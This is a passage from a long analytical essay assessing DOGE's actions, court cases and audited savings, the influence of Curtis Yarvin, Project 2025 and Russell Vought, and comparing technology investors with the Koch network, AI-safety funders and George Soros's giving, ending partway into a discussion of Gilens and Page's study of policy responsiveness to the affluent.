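DOGE's most drastic action was against the US Agency for International Development (USAID), the foreign aid agency, with about 10,000 staff. Trump had frozen foreign aid by a separate order on his first day. In early February, the administration put USAID's security officials on leave after they tried to keep DOGE staff out of restricted areas. Musk called USAID "a criminal organization" and boasted of "feeding USAID into the wood chipper", according to The Fiscal Times' *DOGE Is Officially Done* (2026). Secretary of State Marco Rubio cancelled 83 per cent of its programmes in March and moved the rest into his department in July.

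Analysts estimate that the closure led to hundreds of thousands of avoidable deaths. Musk denies this, and wrote in 2026 that his critics "cannot cite a single name". The estimates come from models that compare expected deaths with and without the aid, so they do not identify individuals. The New York Times columnist Nicholas Kristof replied with individual cases, including Achol Deng, an eight-year-old girl in South Sudan who died after losing access to HIV medicine that cost 12 cents a day.

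### What the courts stopped and allowed

Unions, states and charities sued over almost everything DOGE did. Lower courts often blocked its actions, but higher courts let many of them go ahead while the cases continued. In March 2025 a federal judge in Maryland, Theodore Chuang, found that Musk and DOGE had probably violated the Constitution by closing USAID, because Musk was exercising powers that belong to properly appointed officials and because Congress had created the agency by law. An appeals court suspended his order ten days later. USAID had been mostly dismantled before any court could have reached a final judgment.

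In April, the Supreme Court paused an order to rehire thousands of probationary workers. In June, it allowed DOGE staff into Social Security records, which the government said they needed to find fraud and waste. In July, it let agencies go on planning mass layoffs, without deciding whether any particular plan was legal.

Later disclosures made some of DOGE's conduct look worse. In January 2026 the Justice Department told a court that a DOGE employee at the Social Security Administration had signed a "voter data agreement" with a political group that wanted to overturn election results in certain states. The agency said it had seen no evidence that any data reached the group. This is the closest thing in DOGE's record to an attack on elections, but nothing in the filing connects it to Musk or any other investor.

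On 21 October 2026, Judge Denise Cote ruled that the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) broke the law by giving DOGE millions of employee records. She found that the government had no credible explanation for why DOGE needed personal information to modernise the office, according to FedScoop's *OPM illegally shared millions of employee records with DOGE, federal judge rules* (2026).

Officials did not always obey court orders promptly. In February 2025 Judge Amir Ali found that they had kept foreign aid frozen despite his order to release it. But the administration usually appealed unfavourable rulings, and often won. In 2021 Vance had advised Trump to defy the courts over dismissals, but Trump rarely needed to do so on that subject.

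### What the auditors found

DOGE claimed $215 billion in savings on a web page called the Wall of Receipts, including about $110 billion from contracts, grants and leases that it listed individually. GAO's *DOGE Wall of Receipts* (2026) checked the list against government records and found that much of it was wrong or impossible to verify.

DOGE said it calculated contract savings by subtracting the amount the government had already committed from the most it could ever spend. If a contract allowed up to $10 million of work over ten years and an agency had committed $2 million, cancelling it would count as a saving of $8 million, even if the agency had never intended to order the rest. GAO could confirm the use of this method for only 27.5 per cent of the claimed contract savings.

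DOGE also reported every contract on the list as terminated, but agencies had taken no termination action on 2,503 of them, which accounted for $27.4 billion of the $61 billion in claimed savings. One was a contract for computer support at more than 700 military medical sites, for which DOGE claimed $1.7 billion. Defence officials had explained the work to DOGE, which agreed to leave the contract alone, but the claim stayed on the page. DOGE also claimed $4 billion in savings on an Air Force contract after the Air Force lowered the contract's spending limit by $3.75 billion. An official told the auditors that the Air Force could raise the limit again if it needed the work.

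The auditors examined 21 defence and health contracts in detail, including these two, and found that agencies had taken back $77.8 million already committed to the contracts. Lower spending limits might save more later. At least one error understated DOGE's savings, as it claimed nothing for a health contract from which officials had recovered about $50 million.

GAO could not verify DOGE's method for 96 per cent of the claimed grant savings because DOGE gave too little information. Of the 264 leases listed, 108 were already set to end before DOGE existed. DOGE had earlier removed another 415 from the list because agencies were no longer considering ending them. By the end of March 2025, DOGE had also removed USAID's contract numbers from public view, and the auditors could trace many of those contracts only because they had already downloaded the list.

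The government's commitments for contracts, grants and leases rose from $1.97 trillion in fiscal year 2024 to $2.04 trillion in fiscal year 2025. They might have risen faster without DOGE, and fiscal year 2025 began almost four months before Trump took office. Even so, the savings were far too small to show up in the total.

A second audit, GAO's *DOGE Information on Personnel and Ethics Activities* (2026), tried to establish who worked for DOGE. It identified 206 people with posts in the Executive Office of the President between January 2025 and January 2026, including 27 special government employees. At least 128 had left by the end of that period. The count omits people who worked only in agency teams, so DOGE as a whole was larger.

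The Executive Office did not give the auditors its staff's training records or financial disclosures, and ten agencies did not provide the requested information in time. Nine others supplied information on 64 people, of whom 49 had completed ethics training and 38 had filed financial disclosures. Some of those who had not filed were on loan and should have filed with their usual employer. The auditors also sent two letters for Musk to Tesla offices and received no reply, although someone signed for both.

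A third review covered DOGE's access to data at six agencies. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Agencies withheld records needed to verify DOGE data safeguards, GAO says* that the auditors could not establish how far that access had extended or whether DOGE staff had followed security rules, and that two agencies disputed the auditors' authority to ask.

This secrecy gives critics a fair argument. DOGE's general aim was public, but it hid many details of its work, and a court has found part of that work illegal, which meets some of the definition of a conspiracy. The secrecy alone doesn't show what DOGE was hiding, though, because officials who have been careless with data or exaggerated their savings also have reasons to avoid auditors.

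### An ending without a report

Musk left at the end of May 2025. DOGE had in effect shut down by late that year, according to *DOGE's official July 4 expiration date leaves a lasting legacy* (Williams, 2026). The temporary organisation ended on schedule on 4 July 2026. The founding order did not abolish the wider DOGE Service, and many of its former staff still work in government. But the president's proposed budget included no money for it, according to *DOGE won't get a closing report detailing savings or workforce cuts* (WTOP News, 2026).

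Days before DOGE's end date, a Republican congressman asked Russell Vought, director of the Office of Management and Budget, whether anyone would document what DOGE had achieved. Vought replied, "We have no plans to do kind of a closing DOGE report."

DOGE's defenders point to staffing more than money. In *DOGE Fell Short of Its Big Promises*, published on the conservative site Townhall, Bolt (2026) called a 12 per cent cut in the federal workforce "a major success" but accepted that DOGE had missed its other goals. Someone who thinks the government employs too many people can reasonably agree, since few presidents have cut the workforce so fast. But pay and benefits for civilian staff are only about a twentieth of federal spending, so even a cut this large saves little. Jessica Riedl of the Brookings Institution, who has long argued for lower spending, dismissed the results as "rounding-error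 savings".

Part of the cut may also be temporary. The Fiscal Times reports that the government advertised more than 104,000 jobs in the first five months of 2026, up from roughly 68,000 in the last five months of 2025, though a six-week government shutdown in the earlier period makes the comparison a little unfair. The health department also planned to hire 12,000 people in 2026, after laying off about 10,000 in 2025. The tax agency, which had lost more than a quarter of its staff, got permission to hire 8,000 people quickly.

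### Yarvin's essay as a playbook

In The Nerd Reich's *'Reboot' Revealed*, written about three weeks into Trump's term, Gil Duran called DOGE "just a rebranded version of RAGE", Yarvin's plan to retire all government employees. He compared five steps from Yarvin's 2022 essay with Musk's actions and concluded that Musk was following the playbook "step by step". Later events make it possible to check each step. The last column of the table below gives the position of Project 2025, a policy programme that the Heritage Foundation published in 2023, or of Vought, who wrote one of its chapters.

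| Step | Yarvin in 2022 | What had happened by July 2026 | Project 2025 or Vought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Install a chief executive | A hired executive governs and Trump only supervises | Musk left after four months and Trump kept governing | The president controls the agencies himself |
| Purge the bureaucracy | Replace the old staff | Staffing fell by more than 11 per cent, then hiring picked up | Make policy officials easier to dismiss |
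| Build a loyal army | Train experts in every field before the election | DOGE recruited at least 206 people at speed, many of them young engineers | Vet and train appointees before the election |
| Dismantle institutions | Close most of them and govern without Congress or the courts | USAID closed, while Congress and the courts kept working | Shrink USAID and abolish the Department of Education |
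| Seize information | Take over journalism, universities and social media | Musk owned X, but newspapers and universities stayed independent | End federal money for public broadcasting |

Duran's closest parallel to DOGE is a passage in which Yarvin describes a "landing force". Trump would send it into the agencies on temporary appointments, without waiting for Senate confirmation, and its first job would be "to understand the government" before anyone tried to run it. DOGE's teams entered agencies in much this way. Musk also fit Yarvin's call for an experienced business executive to be in charge.

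Other steps fit badly. Musk never governed in Trump's place, and in March 2025 Trump told his cabinet that they, not Musk, would decide on staffing. Yarvin wanted the loyal army to be a party that had spent years building up expertise, but most of DOGE's engineers had no experience of government, a difference Duran acknowledges. Musk cannot have been following the social media step when he began buying Twitter shares in January 2022, because Yarvin published the essay three months later.

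The purge remains, but it is weak evidence that the investors were carrying out Yarvin's programme, because Trump and Vought both wanted it for their own reasons. Suppose, again for illustration, that a large cut in staff had a probability of 0.9 if the investors were carrying out the programme and 0.7 if they were not. The cut would then raise the probability that they were doing so from 10 per cent to only 12.5 per cent.

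Stronger evidence comes from two people who had advised DOGE. They told the Washington Post that Yarvin's writing had influenced its staff, in an article reprinted as Jamison and Dwoskin's *Curtis Yarvin helped inspire DOGE. Now he scorns it*. One said it was "an open secret that everyone in policymaking roles has read Yarvin". The article also cites two anonymous sources, possibly the same people, who said that Marc Andreessen helped recruit DOGE's staff. If so, at least two technology investors worked together on DOGE.

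But the same testimony also counts against the idea of a playbook. One adviser rejected the idea that Andreessen, Sacks, Musk, Vance and Trump sat at dinner and decided to put Yarvin's ideas into practice. According to the advisers, Yarvin gave some of Musk's lieutenants a way to see budget cuts as part of a larger struggle against the universities, the press and the civil service. This shared outlook may well have made them bolder. Joshua Tait, a historian of conservatism, thinks DOGE would probably have existed without Yarvin, who supplied "a justifying framework for it".

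### Project 2025 and Russell Vought

Project 2025 is a more obvious source for many of the same actions. More than a hundred conservative organisations backed it. It proposed abolishing the Department of Education and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which polices lenders, and restoring Schedule F, Trump's 2020 order that made policy officials easier to dismiss. Trump said during the campaign that he knew nothing about Project 2025. After winning, he put Vought back in charge of the budget office, which he had run in Trump's first term.

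Vought had been pursuing these aims for years. In 2020 he proposed moving 88 per cent of his office's staff into Schedule F. He has also long argued that presidents may refuse to spend money Congress has approved, a practice called impoundment that a 1974 law restricts. In a 2023 speech that ProPublica later published, he said he wanted civil servants "to be traumatically affected" and to dread going to work.

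His aims also outlasted DOGE. In August 2025, three months after Musk left, the administration announced that it would withhold $4.9 billion in foreign aid by letting the authority to spend it expire, and the Supreme Court let it withhold most of the money. In February 2026 the personnel office completed a new version of Schedule F, which it expected to cover about 50,000 posts. If DOGE had been the centre of the project, its closure should have slowed the work much more.

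How far Vought directed DOGE is less certain. The New Republic's *Trump Is Actually Failing Fast—and the Rabid MAGA Bigwigs Know It* (2025) describes him as "pulling the strings" with Musk as his frontman, but that is a hostile columnist's judgement. The two men worked towards the same result at the consumer bureau. Musk posted "CFPB RIP" on the day in February 2025 that Trump made Vought its acting head. Coordination is enough to explain this, even if Vought did not direct Musk. Musk had already promised in a newspaper article to work closely with the budget office.

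Project 2025 does not explain everything either. Its chapter on foreign aid proposed cutting USAID's budget to its pre-pandemic level and bringing the agency under firmer political control, but the administration closed the agency within weeks.

Duran treats the Heritage Foundation as a partner in the plan, and points to the Reboot conference that it attended with technology investors in 2024. This makes his account fit more of the facts, but if the plan includes Project 2025, then much of it is the conservative movement's published programme, which the investors joined late. The Bulwark similarly argues that Trump's instincts and his closest advisers explain far more of what the administration did than Yarvin's influence does.

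### What neither source explains

Vought's programme best explains DOGE's targets and the changes that lasted. Neither it nor Yarvin's ideas explain DOGE's methods, which came largely from Musk's companies. Musk had cut Twitter's staff by more than half within weeks of buying it and then asked some people to come back. Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography describes Musk's rule for factories, which is to delete parts until you have to put at least a tenth of them back. A manager who follows that rule would be likely to dismiss nuclear safety staff and then hurry to rehire them, as the Energy Department did in February 2025.

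Musk's business interests may explain some of DOGE's choices. DOGE cut staff at agencies that regulate his companies, including the road safety agency that investigates Tesla's driving software. The White House said Musk would excuse himself from any matter where he had a conflict of interest. Because the Executive Office withheld its financial disclosures from GAO, outsiders cannot check whether he and his staff did so. If he used DOGE to weaken his own regulators, that would be a serious abuse of office, but self-interest would be enough to explain it, without any political theory.

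Loyalty to Trump's priorities explains the uneven cuts better than efficiency or neoreaction. A programme to retire all government employees would not have spared Homeland Security. A serious attempt to save $2 trillion would have concentrated on pensions, healthcare and defence, where most of the money goes, rather than on foreign aid and education officials. Critics see the choice of targets as proof that saving money was a pretext. It may also reflect how little Musk knew about the budget when he made the promise, and how few of the large programmes Trump was willing to cut.

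### Yarvin's verdict

Yarvin told the Washington Post that he had never met Musk, and compared DOGE to an orchestra of chimpanzees trying to perform Wagner. His complaints about particular decisions are more useful as evidence. On education and science, the administration did the opposite of what he advised. In a March 2025 essay, quoted at length in The Nerd Reich's *Curtis Yarvin Fears His Authoritarian Fantasy Is Flopping* (2025), he gave the administration a C- and asked why it wanted to close the Department of Education when it could use the department to remake every school. He also wanted to win over government scientists with more money and less paperwork, but DOGE was dismissing them.

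Yarvin praised DOGE for finding a legal shortcut to dismiss probationary staff, and The New Republic reports that he was delighted by Vought's readiness to impound money. But his main complaint was the lack of a design. "Trump always has the right reflexes. But a reflex is not a plan," he wrote in a passage that emptywheel's *Yarvin On Trump And His Henchmen* quotes.

Danielle Allen, a political philosopher at Harvard who debated Yarvin in 2025, rejects his attempt to distance himself. She told the Washington Post that there was "no question" his work offered a blueprint for DOGE, and that the bad results came from flaws in his theory. She also doubts that he is "a reliable witness to his own views". Those views have changed. The blogger Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten's *Moldbug Sold Out* that the young Yarvin feared exactly the kind of populist movement he later supported. An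 official who wanted to follow Yarvin would therefore have had to choose between his earlier and later views.

By October 2025 Yarvin was writing that the second Trump revolution was failing "because it deserves to fail", according to The Nerd Reich's *Panicked Curtis Yarvin—JD Vance guru—Plans to Flee USA*. In December he called the administration a tragedy and said it had become "too well-integrated with the permanent government", according to The Independent's *Commentator who reportedly influenced JD Vance’s politics calls Trump admin a ‘failure’*. Mediaite's *Philosopher Who Influenced JD Vance Calls the Trump Administration a ‘Tragedy’* quotes his explanation that "Trump does not actually want full power." In the same post he predicted that the Republicans would suffer a crushing defeat in the midterms unless there was a sharp new conflict or crisis.

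## How do other donor networks compare?

Yarvin complained that Trump's administration had reflexes and no plan. The industrialists Charles and David Koch built a donor network that did have a plan, and political scientists have documented it in detail.

### The Koch network

In 2003 Charles Koch invited a few friends to Chicago for lectures on libertarian philosophy and free-market economics. Fewer than twenty business leaders came, and even fewer attended the next meeting. *When Political Mega-Donors Join Forces* (Hertel-Fernandez, Skocpol and Sclar, 2022) describes how these seminars grew into twice-yearly gatherings at expensive resorts, with members promising at least $100,000 a year to the network's causes. By the mid-2010s more than 400 people attended, and in 2014 they pledged just under $300 million.

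The money supported an organisation on the scale of a political party. In late 2015 it had 1,200 full-time staff in 107 offices, about three and a half times as many people as the Republican Party's national and congressional committees, according to a Politico count cited in *The Koch Effect* (Skocpol and Hertel-Fernandez, 2016). Its largest group, Americans for Prosperity, had paid directors in 34 states, whom head office appointed and could remove. Other groups courted veterans, young people and Latinos, and a data company kept files on voters.

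The network also described its strategy in a 2015 prospectus for donors. It would first pay for academic research, then get think tanks to turn the research into proposals, then lobby officials, and mobilise voters if lobbying was not enough.

The clearest sign that the Koch network had a plan is how it reacted to losing. After Barack Obama won re-election in 2012, its leaders postponed their January seminar until April so that they could show donors a review of what had gone wrong. During that campaign, about half of the network's political money that researchers could trace had gone to outside groups such as the Chamber of Commerce and the National Rifle Association. Afterwards, nearly all the traceable money went to groups the Kochs controlled.

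To measure how donor networks affected the Republican Party, Skocpol and Hertel-Fernandez added up the yearly budgets of the main organisations on the right. The party's own committees controlled 53 per cent of the total in 2002 and 30 per cent in 2014. Koch groups accounted for about three-quarters of the budgets of organisations founded between those years.

Republican politicians moved towards the network's positions in the same period. Americans for Prosperity asked members of Congress to pledge to oppose any climate law that raised government revenue overall. The share of Republican senators who had signed rose from 26 per cent in the 2009–10 Congress to 56 per cent in the 2013–14 Congress. In 2011, 12 of the 29 states where the group had a paid director restricted the bargaining rights of public employees, compared with 3 of the other 22 (the count seems to include Washington, DC).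 After the researchers allowed for party control, union membership and unemployment, a director's presence still raised the probability of such a law by 28 percentage points.

These figures don't prove that the network caused the changes. It may have hired directors where it expected to win, and a senator may sign a pledge he already agrees with. Skocpol and Hertel-Fernandez say they are still trying to separate the network's influence from everything else that pushed Republicans to the right.

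The network fought other businesses on some issues. It campaigned to abolish the Export-Import Bank, a federal agency whose loan guarantees mostly benefit Boeing, Caterpillar and General Electric. The Chamber of Commerce defended the bank, and Congress let its lending authority lapse for about five months in 2015 before restoring it. *Billionaires against Big Business* (Skocpol, 2016) found that such splits between the network and the Chamber widened between 2007 and 2014. A shared belief in free markets could explain these splits, which a common business interest cannot.

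The Koch network could not choose its party's presidential candidate. The Kochs and many of their donors opposed Trump in 2016, while other members, including the Mercer and DeVos families, came to support him. The network's seminars did not try to force agreement. Splits over candidates are therefore only weak evidence that donors have no long-term project to change a party's ideas.

### What the technology investors have and lack

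The Rockbridge Network is the closest equivalent to the Koch seminars among the technology investors. Like the seminars, it charges members $100,000 or more, holds retreats, shows donors a prospectus and divides the work among specialised groups. But its 2024 budget was only about a quarter of what Koch donors pledged ten years earlier, and most of its publicly known members made their money outside technology.

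The nine investors share no budget, staff or written strategy, though they are often in contact through chats, company boards and conferences. Fairshake and Leading the Future have money, staff and a method, but each exists to get favourable rules for one industry.

Technology investors' political funding also depends heavily on Elon Musk. In 2024 alone, he gave about as much as all the Koch donors had pledged ten years earlier. After quarrelling with Trump in 2025, Musk announced a new party and then abandoned it. The Koch network, by contrast, conducted a review and reorganised after its defeat in 2012.

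The investors have had some effect on the Republican Party. They helped Vance rise, and the party adopted much of what the cryptocurrency industry wanted. But when they asked Congress to stop states from regulating AI, nearly every Republican senator voted against them.

The Koch seminars also show how hard it is for a large donor group to keep its papers private. Security was tight and the network does not publish a list of members, but a letter from Charles Koch naming more than 200 guests at a June 2010 seminar became public that autumn. Reporters later obtained secret recordings and a crumpled schedule left in a hotel room. Rockbridge's prospectus reached Reuters in 2024. Nobody has found a similar document in which the investors agree to replace democratic government, and its absence counts against a large plan more than a small one.

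### The funders of AI safety

Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, fund a network that shares several features with the Kochs'. Their foundation has no staff and works through Coefficient Giving, which they co-founded, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*. Coefficient Giving was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. It has given away $7 billion and expects to give $2 billion in 2026, Smith (2026) reports in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. Much of this money goes to global health and animal welfare. Many of its early employees sympathised with effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to look for the ways of doing the most good. Coefficient Giving was also funding work on the dangers of AI years before most donors took an interest.

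In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying for more than a dozen AI policy fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Lazzaro (2023) recounts in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* that the three senators working most closely with the majority leader on AI laws each had one of these fellows. So did Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had proposed licences for AI developers and whose fellow had come straight from OpenAI. A 1970 law lets nonprofits pay people who work temporarily in government.

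The critics in Politico's report feared that the fellows would turn Congress's attention to distant catastrophes and away from rules that would restrict AI companies immediately. They also distrusted the funder's connections. The Chronicle of Philanthropy noted that Open Philanthropy was an early backer of OpenAI. Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, and Holden Karnofsky, who helped found Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei.

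In December 2023, a second Politico article reported that the research organisation RAND had helped shape President Biden's order on AI after receiving more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year. RAND's policy is that funders do not determine its findings. Its chief executive, Jason Matheny, told staff that its analyses "informed new export controls", according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*.

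Open Philanthropy helped start the nonprofit that now runs the fellowships, the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Horizon has placed nine fellows with Republicans in Congress and six with Democrats. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told the Examiner that it is a conflict of interest for fellows to work on policies in which their funder has a stake. Horizon replied that it takes no policy positions, does not choose fellows for their ideology, and leaves their work to the offices that host them. Some fellows have published criticism of the more apocalyptic claims about AI.

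Horizon's reply answers the suggestion that its funder gives orders, but a donor can influence Congress without doing so. By paying to train people who know about AI risk, the funder makes sure that legislators hear about it. That fits the definition of a joint plan, since the funder and Horizon share a stated aim and divide the work. Lazzaro goes too far in calling the influence covert, because Open Philanthropy (2022) listed its $2,869,940 grant for that year's fellows on its website. Still, someone meeting a senator's aide might not know who paid the aide's salary.

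Two years later Sacks made almost the opposite accusation. In October 2025 Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark published an essay in which he called AI "a real and mysterious creature" and urged companies to be open about what they are building, as 404 Media reported. Sacks responded that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was harming start-ups, according to *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025). Regulatory capture usually means that an industry controls its regulator, but Sacks was accusing Anthropic of seeking rules that smaller rivals could not afford to follow.

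Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Nolan (2025) reported in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* that Hoffman defended Anthropic and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a rebuttal. Amodei pointed out that the California law his company had supported put its main duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. He added that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers.

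The revenue threshold is good evidence against the charge, because it mostly spares start-ups from the law. The law could still help Anthropic against a large competitor that spends less on safety. Sacks had an interest in the dispute too, as his firm invests in AI start-ups.

The critics Politico quoted thought the safety funders were protecting AI companies from regulation, while Sacks thought the funders' allies were causing too much regulation. Both inferred a hidden aim from personal ties and a possible gain, and Duran often reasons the same way about Sacks and his friends. To be consistent, a reader would have to accept this reasoning in all three cases or ask each accuser for the kind of documents and budgets that researchers found for the Kochs.

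Ties alone can link a donor to almost any group. The Heritage Foundation has also taken Horizon fellows, so a map of connections could put Moskovitz, a Democratic donor, two steps from Project 2025. His network's ties to Anthropic are closer. Smith wrote in September 2026 that Anthropic's executives favoured Coefficient Giving, which was likely to be one of two main channels for charitable money from the planned stock market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Smith that his organisation was "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation".

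### The TESCREAL bundle

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres put both sides of this quarrel in one group. In a 2024 article in the journal First Monday, they argue that seven philosophies popular in Silicon Valley form a "bundle", which they call TESCREAL after the initials:

- transhumanism, the use of technology to improve human bodies and minds
- extropianism, an early and mostly libertarian branch of transhumanism
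- singularitarianism, the expectation that machines will soon far surpass people and transform the world
- cosmism, in its modern form, which looks forward to humanity merging with machines and spreading through space
- rationalism, here meaning an online community devoted to better reasoning
- effective altruism
- longtermism, the view that protecting the distant future is a moral priority

Gebru and Torres trace the bundle back to twentieth-century eugenics, the attempt to improve humanity by controlling who has children. They say the bundle drives the race to build artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most things a person can. In their view, promises of utopia and warnings of extinction distract from the harm companies are doing now.

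The historical links are real. Nick Bostrom helped found the World Transhumanist Association in 1998 and later wrote some of longtermism's founding texts. Thiel gave more than $1 million to the research institute of Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known rationalist. Andreessen put "TESCREAList" in his Twitter profile for a time, perhaps as a joke.

Critics object that shared intellectual origins do not make these philosophies a single movement. James Hughes, a left-wing transhumanist, and Eli Sennesh wrote in 2023 that the theory resembles a conspiracy theory and groups together philosophies that contradict one another. The writer Ozy Brennan argued in the magazine Asterisk that Torres treats a varied set of people as a single bloc and takes thought experiments out of context. Asterisk is not neutral, since it has ties to effective altruism, but the objection has merit. Torres replies that both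 those who fear advanced AI and those who want it soon agree on the essential point, that it will decide humanity's future.

That would be a shared outlook at most. People can agree that a technology is very important and still want opposite things done about it, as the two AI super PAC networks did when they spent millions against each other in New York. Thiel's later opinions also show how little an old donation can reveal. According to recordings that newspapers obtained, he said in private lectures in 2025 that a modern Antichrist would be "someone like Greta or Eliezer", meaning the climate activist Greta Thunberg and Yudkowsky.

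### How George Soros's giving became a conspiracy story

Some grant applicants to Open Philanthropy thought they were dealing with George Soros's Open Society Foundations, according to *Big news from Open Philanthropy Coefficient Giving today*, the post announcing Open Philanthropy's new name. Soros, a Hungarian-born investor, survived the Nazi occupation of Budapest as a Jewish child and later studied under Karl Popper in London. He named his foundations after *The Open Society and Its Enemies*, in which Popper attacked the conspiracy theory of society. The foundations say he has given them more than $32 billion, and they publish their grants.

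Soros's political spending is open to the same criticism as anyone else's. His family and the Lewis family provided the first money for the Democracy Alliance, a club of liberal donors founded in 2005. Its members pay $30,000 a year in dues and promise at least $200,000 to approved groups. Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues cite a journalist's account that the biggest donors had great influence behind the scenes. But the rules encouraged every member to lobby for a favourite cause, and by 2016 the list of approved groups and funds had grown to more than 180. The Alliance had staff and regular meetings, but its strategy was never as unified as the Kochs'.

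The conspiracy story about Soros goes much further. In September 2015 Soros wrote that the European Union should accept at least a million asylum seekers a year, and in 2016 he lowered the figure to 300,000. In 2017 Viktor Orbán's government sent Hungarian households a questionnaire about a "Soros plan" to bring in a million migrants a year. It also put up posters of Soros laughing, and vandals wrote antisemitic insults on some of them. Soros published a rebuttal accusing the government of distorting his views. The government denied that the campaign was antisemitic, but in 2018 Orbán described his opponents as an enemy that hid, speculated with money and had no homeland.

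A published opinion, already out of date, had come to be treated as a secret plan. From there, people easily come to see grants to charities that advise refugees as proof that Soros sends the refugees. They also credit him with events that have separate causes, such as a currency crisis, a street protest and a prosecutor's decision. Once they believe this, they take his published accounts for a front and his denials for further deceit. The resulting story repeats the main idea of *The Protocols of the Elders of Zion*, a Russian forgery of 1903 in which Jewish leaders secretly direct banks, newspapers and revolutions.

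Such stories can put people in danger. In October 2018 a man who sent bombs to prominent critics of Trump put one in Soros's mailbox. Some powerful people still attack Soros in similar terms. In 2023 Musk compared him to Magneto, a comic-book villain who survived the Holocaust, and wrote that Soros "hates humanity". When critics called this antisemitic, Musk denied it and said he would keep voicing his opinions. In 2025 Trump called for racketeering charges against Soros and his son over violent protests, which their foundations deny funding.

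Some of the same steps appear in writing about the technology investors. Critics quote Thiel's 2009 essay as a programme for government, although in it he recommended escaping from politics. Maps of connections can make an investment look like control. Duran treats the cuts to foreign aid as part of Yarvin's programme and gives too little weight to Trump's and Vought's separate reasons for making them.

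The worst steps are mostly missing from the argument about technology investors. Duran and Bria work from public records, so new records could prove them wrong, and they do not base their case on anyone's ancestry. A few commentators, however, explain the politics of Musk, Thiel and Sacks partly by their childhood years in southern Africa. Upbringing can shape a person's views, but it isn't evidence of an agreement among the three men.

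The investors' associates have also held far more official power than Soros ever has. Musk's staff, for example, gained access to the government's payment systems, which Soros's staff never did.

### The networks against the tests

The table applies the same five tests for a joint plan to each network. Only the Koch network does well on most of them. Doing well on these tests does not imply that a plan is secret or wrong.

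| Test | Koch network | Technology investors | AI safety funders | Soros's giving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do members act against their separate interests? | Sometimes: it opposed subsidies that large businesses wanted | Seldom: Musk's election spending is the nearest case | Partly: they give large sums away, but have ties to Anthropic | Often: much of the giving has no business return |
| Do they divide the work? | Yes, among research, lobbying, voter and data groups | Within Rockbridge and single-industry campaigns | Yes: one group funds, and another trains and places fellows | Partly: foundation staff choose grants, but the Democracy Alliance scatters its money |
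| Do they punish those who break ranks? | Head office can remove staff, but donors may back rival candidates | Little sign of it | No known case, and some fellows dissent publicly | No known case, and Alliance members back rival candidates |
| Does a document name the aim and assign tasks? | Yes, in prospectuses for donors | Rockbridge has one for winning elections, but nobody has found one for replacing democracy | Yes, in published grants and programmes | Published grants, but nothing that supports the secret plan |
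| Have forecasts based on the alleged plan come true? | Partly: Republicans moved its way on climate and unions, but the Export-Import Bank survived | Mostly not: the staff cuts came, but Yarvin's more distinctive steps did not | Partly: states passed safety laws, but Congress has not required licences | No: Europe never adopted a quota of a million migrants a year |

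## Is concentrated private political power dangerous without a plan?

Rich people could weaken a democracy without planning to. If each of a hundred donors asks only for a lower tax or a friendlier regulator, politicians may end up serving those hundred and neglecting everyone else. Political scientists have tried to test whether this has happened in the United States. Other writers argue that concentrating power in a few people can be dangerous, or wrong in itself, even if it has had no measurable effect so far.

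### Does policy follow the rich?

The best-known study is by the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page (2014). They used 1,779 national survey questions from 1981 to 2002 about proposed policy changes. For each proposal, they estimated support among people in the middle of the income scale (the 50th percentile) and near the top (the 90th). They also recorded where interest groups stood and checked whether the change happened within four years.

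The preferences of average citizens predicted policy fairly well when considered alone. Gilens and Page then put average citizens, the affluent and interest groups into one statistical model, which estimates the effect of each while holding the others fixed. The estimated effect of average citizens fell from 0.64 to 0.03, or nearly zero, while the affluent still had an effect of 0.76 and interest groups 0.56. Gilens and Page concluded that average citizens have "little or no independent influence". Journalists called the country an oligarchy, a term Gilens and Page did not apply to it.

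Critics replied that the two income groups mostly want the same things. In *When do the Rich Win?*, Branham, Soroka and Wlezien reanalysed the same data and found that majorities of the affluent and the middle agreed on 89.6 per cent of the proposals. On the other 185, the affluent got their way 98 times and the middle 87 times, a difference that could be due to chance. The affluent did better at getting new policies adopted. Of the changes that only they supported, 37 per cent went through, compared with 26 per cent of those that only the middle supported. Some of their victories were liberal. For example, the abortion pill RU-486 became available when most of the affluent wanted to allow it and most of the middle were opposed.

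When two groups agree this often, it is hard to separate their effects with a statistical model. Bashir (2015) tested the method on artificial data in which he had set the true effect of average citizens at about 0.4, more than half that of the affluent. In over a fifth of his trials, the estimated effect was still close to zero. Gilens defended the result in *Simulating representation*, where he recalculated the margins of error from 2,000 random samples of the data and got almost the same figures as before.

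In *The Insufficiency of “Democracy by Coincidence”* (2015), Gilens gives a better reply to the finding that the groups agree. He argues that ordinary citizens often get the policies they want, but may get them because affluent people want the same policies. Ordinary citizens would then lose out whenever the affluent changed their minds.

The newest criticism concerns how to test this. In his earlier work, Gilens compared income groups using only the proposals on which their support differed by more than ten percentage points. Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, argues that this filter produces Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within each of two sets of data disappears or reverses in the combined data. Four invented proposals show how it works.

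| Proposal | Support among the poor | Support among the affluent | Chance of adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 50% | 30% |
| B | 50% | 70% | 40% |
| C | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| D | 70% | 50% | 30% |

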